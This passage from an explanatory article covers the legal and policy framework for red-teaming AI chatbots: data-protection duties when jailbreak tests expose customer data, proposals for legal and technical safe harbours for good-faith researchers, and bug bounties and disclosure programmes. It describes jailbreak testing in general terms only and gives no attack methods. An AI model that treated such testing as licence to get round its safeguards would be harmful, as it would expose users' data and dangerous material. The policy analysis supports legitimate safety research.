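The model's provider can also have two roles. OpenAI and Anthropic both include a data processing addendum in their business terms, and they act mainly as processors when they generate replies for the bank. But when a provider keeps flagged chats to enforce its own rules, it seems to decide the purpose itself, so there is a good case for treating it as a controller for those records, though the addendum and the details of the monitoring matter. A person whose balance was in a flagged chat might then have to ask both the bank and the provider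 to delete it.

The bank carries much of the contractual risk. Anthropic requires customers to confirm that they have all the rights and permissions needed to submit their inputs, and OpenAI has a similar requirement. A bank that loads real account records into a test must be able to justify this under data protection law, even if the provider has given permission to attempt jailbreaks.

A successful test may also be a personal data breach, if it discloses a customer's balance to someone who isn't authorized to see it. The bank would then have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the service finds the breach first, it has to tell the bank without undue delay. Testing with invented customers avoids most of these problems, although the model might still reproduce a real person's details from its training data.

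Researchers who compare models on their own initiative have no customer to act as controller, so if they save a reply that contains someone's home address, they are normally the controllers of that record. They should delete the record or remove the address before sharing their results.

### The case for a safe harbour

Asking permission is reasonable for a bank that has a contract and can wait a few weeks. It is a bigger obstacle for an outside researcher testing whether the provider's claims are true, because the provider can refuse or not answer.

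In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued, partly from their own experience of testing models, that AI companies' terms and account bans discourage good-faith research. They feared that AI companies would follow social media platforms, which could avoid embarrassing findings by limiting researchers' access, to the public's detriment.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension, which can cut off access halfway through a study even if the company hasn't threatened to sue. The company could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers qualify,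 so that it couldn't favour friendly ones.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. Without such a system, the Gray Swan contestant whose attacks worked on nine models might have to report the same flaw to several companies, each with its own form and timetable.

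Providers have good reasons to keep some control. A researcher and a criminal can send the same prompt, and a classifier can't distinguish their intentions. If providers exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim. A successful test can also produce dangerous material, such as a working method for making a nerve agent, even if the tester's purpose is legitimate.

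These reasons are much stronger against a blanket exemption than against a conditional one. A provider could require testers to register, limit the subjects they test, and report serious flaws privately before publishing them. It could protect a registered account while still blocking dangerous replies. A provider gives up even less by promising not to sue, since the promise need not cover anyone who sells an attack or uses it to cause harm. Tests involving weapons are probably the hard cases, because even a registered researcher shouldn't necessarily get a complete answer.

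Neither OpenAI's May 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's November 2026 policy contains a general promise to protect good-faith jailbreak researchers (a safe harbour). Anthropic can authorise research in advance, which is useful, but a safe harbour would let researchers who meet published conditions begin without asking each time.

Little public evidence exists on suspended testers. One well-documented case involves an image generator, not a chat model. In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney could produce close copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned his account. He opened another to continue the tests and lost access to that too. Providers' totals for banned accounts don't show how common such cases are unless they count researchers separately.

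### Existing routes for testers

OpenAI directs people who find safety or security problems to its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful outputs by email. However, a reporting channel doesn't by itself authorise the attacks used to find a problem.

In a bug bounty, the company invites attacks and sets the rules in advance, so testers know what it permits. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. But the company also chooses the model and the subjects, so a programme that pays for weapons-related jailbreaks doesn't help someone who wants to study bias or bad medical advice.

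Anthropic also has verification programmes for work on cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approved users get access with adjusted safeguards, so that a security researcher, for example, can analyse malicious code without constant refusals. This access does not suit a red-team test of how often the normal safeguards fail, because that test has to run with those safeguards in place.

Paid and invited testing, such as FAR.AI's pre-release work and Gray Swan's private contests, gives the tester permission and sometimes early access. But the provider chooses whom to invite and may restrict what testers publish. A researcher without such an arrangement can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no provider can cut off access, but the results may not apply to the closed models most customers use.
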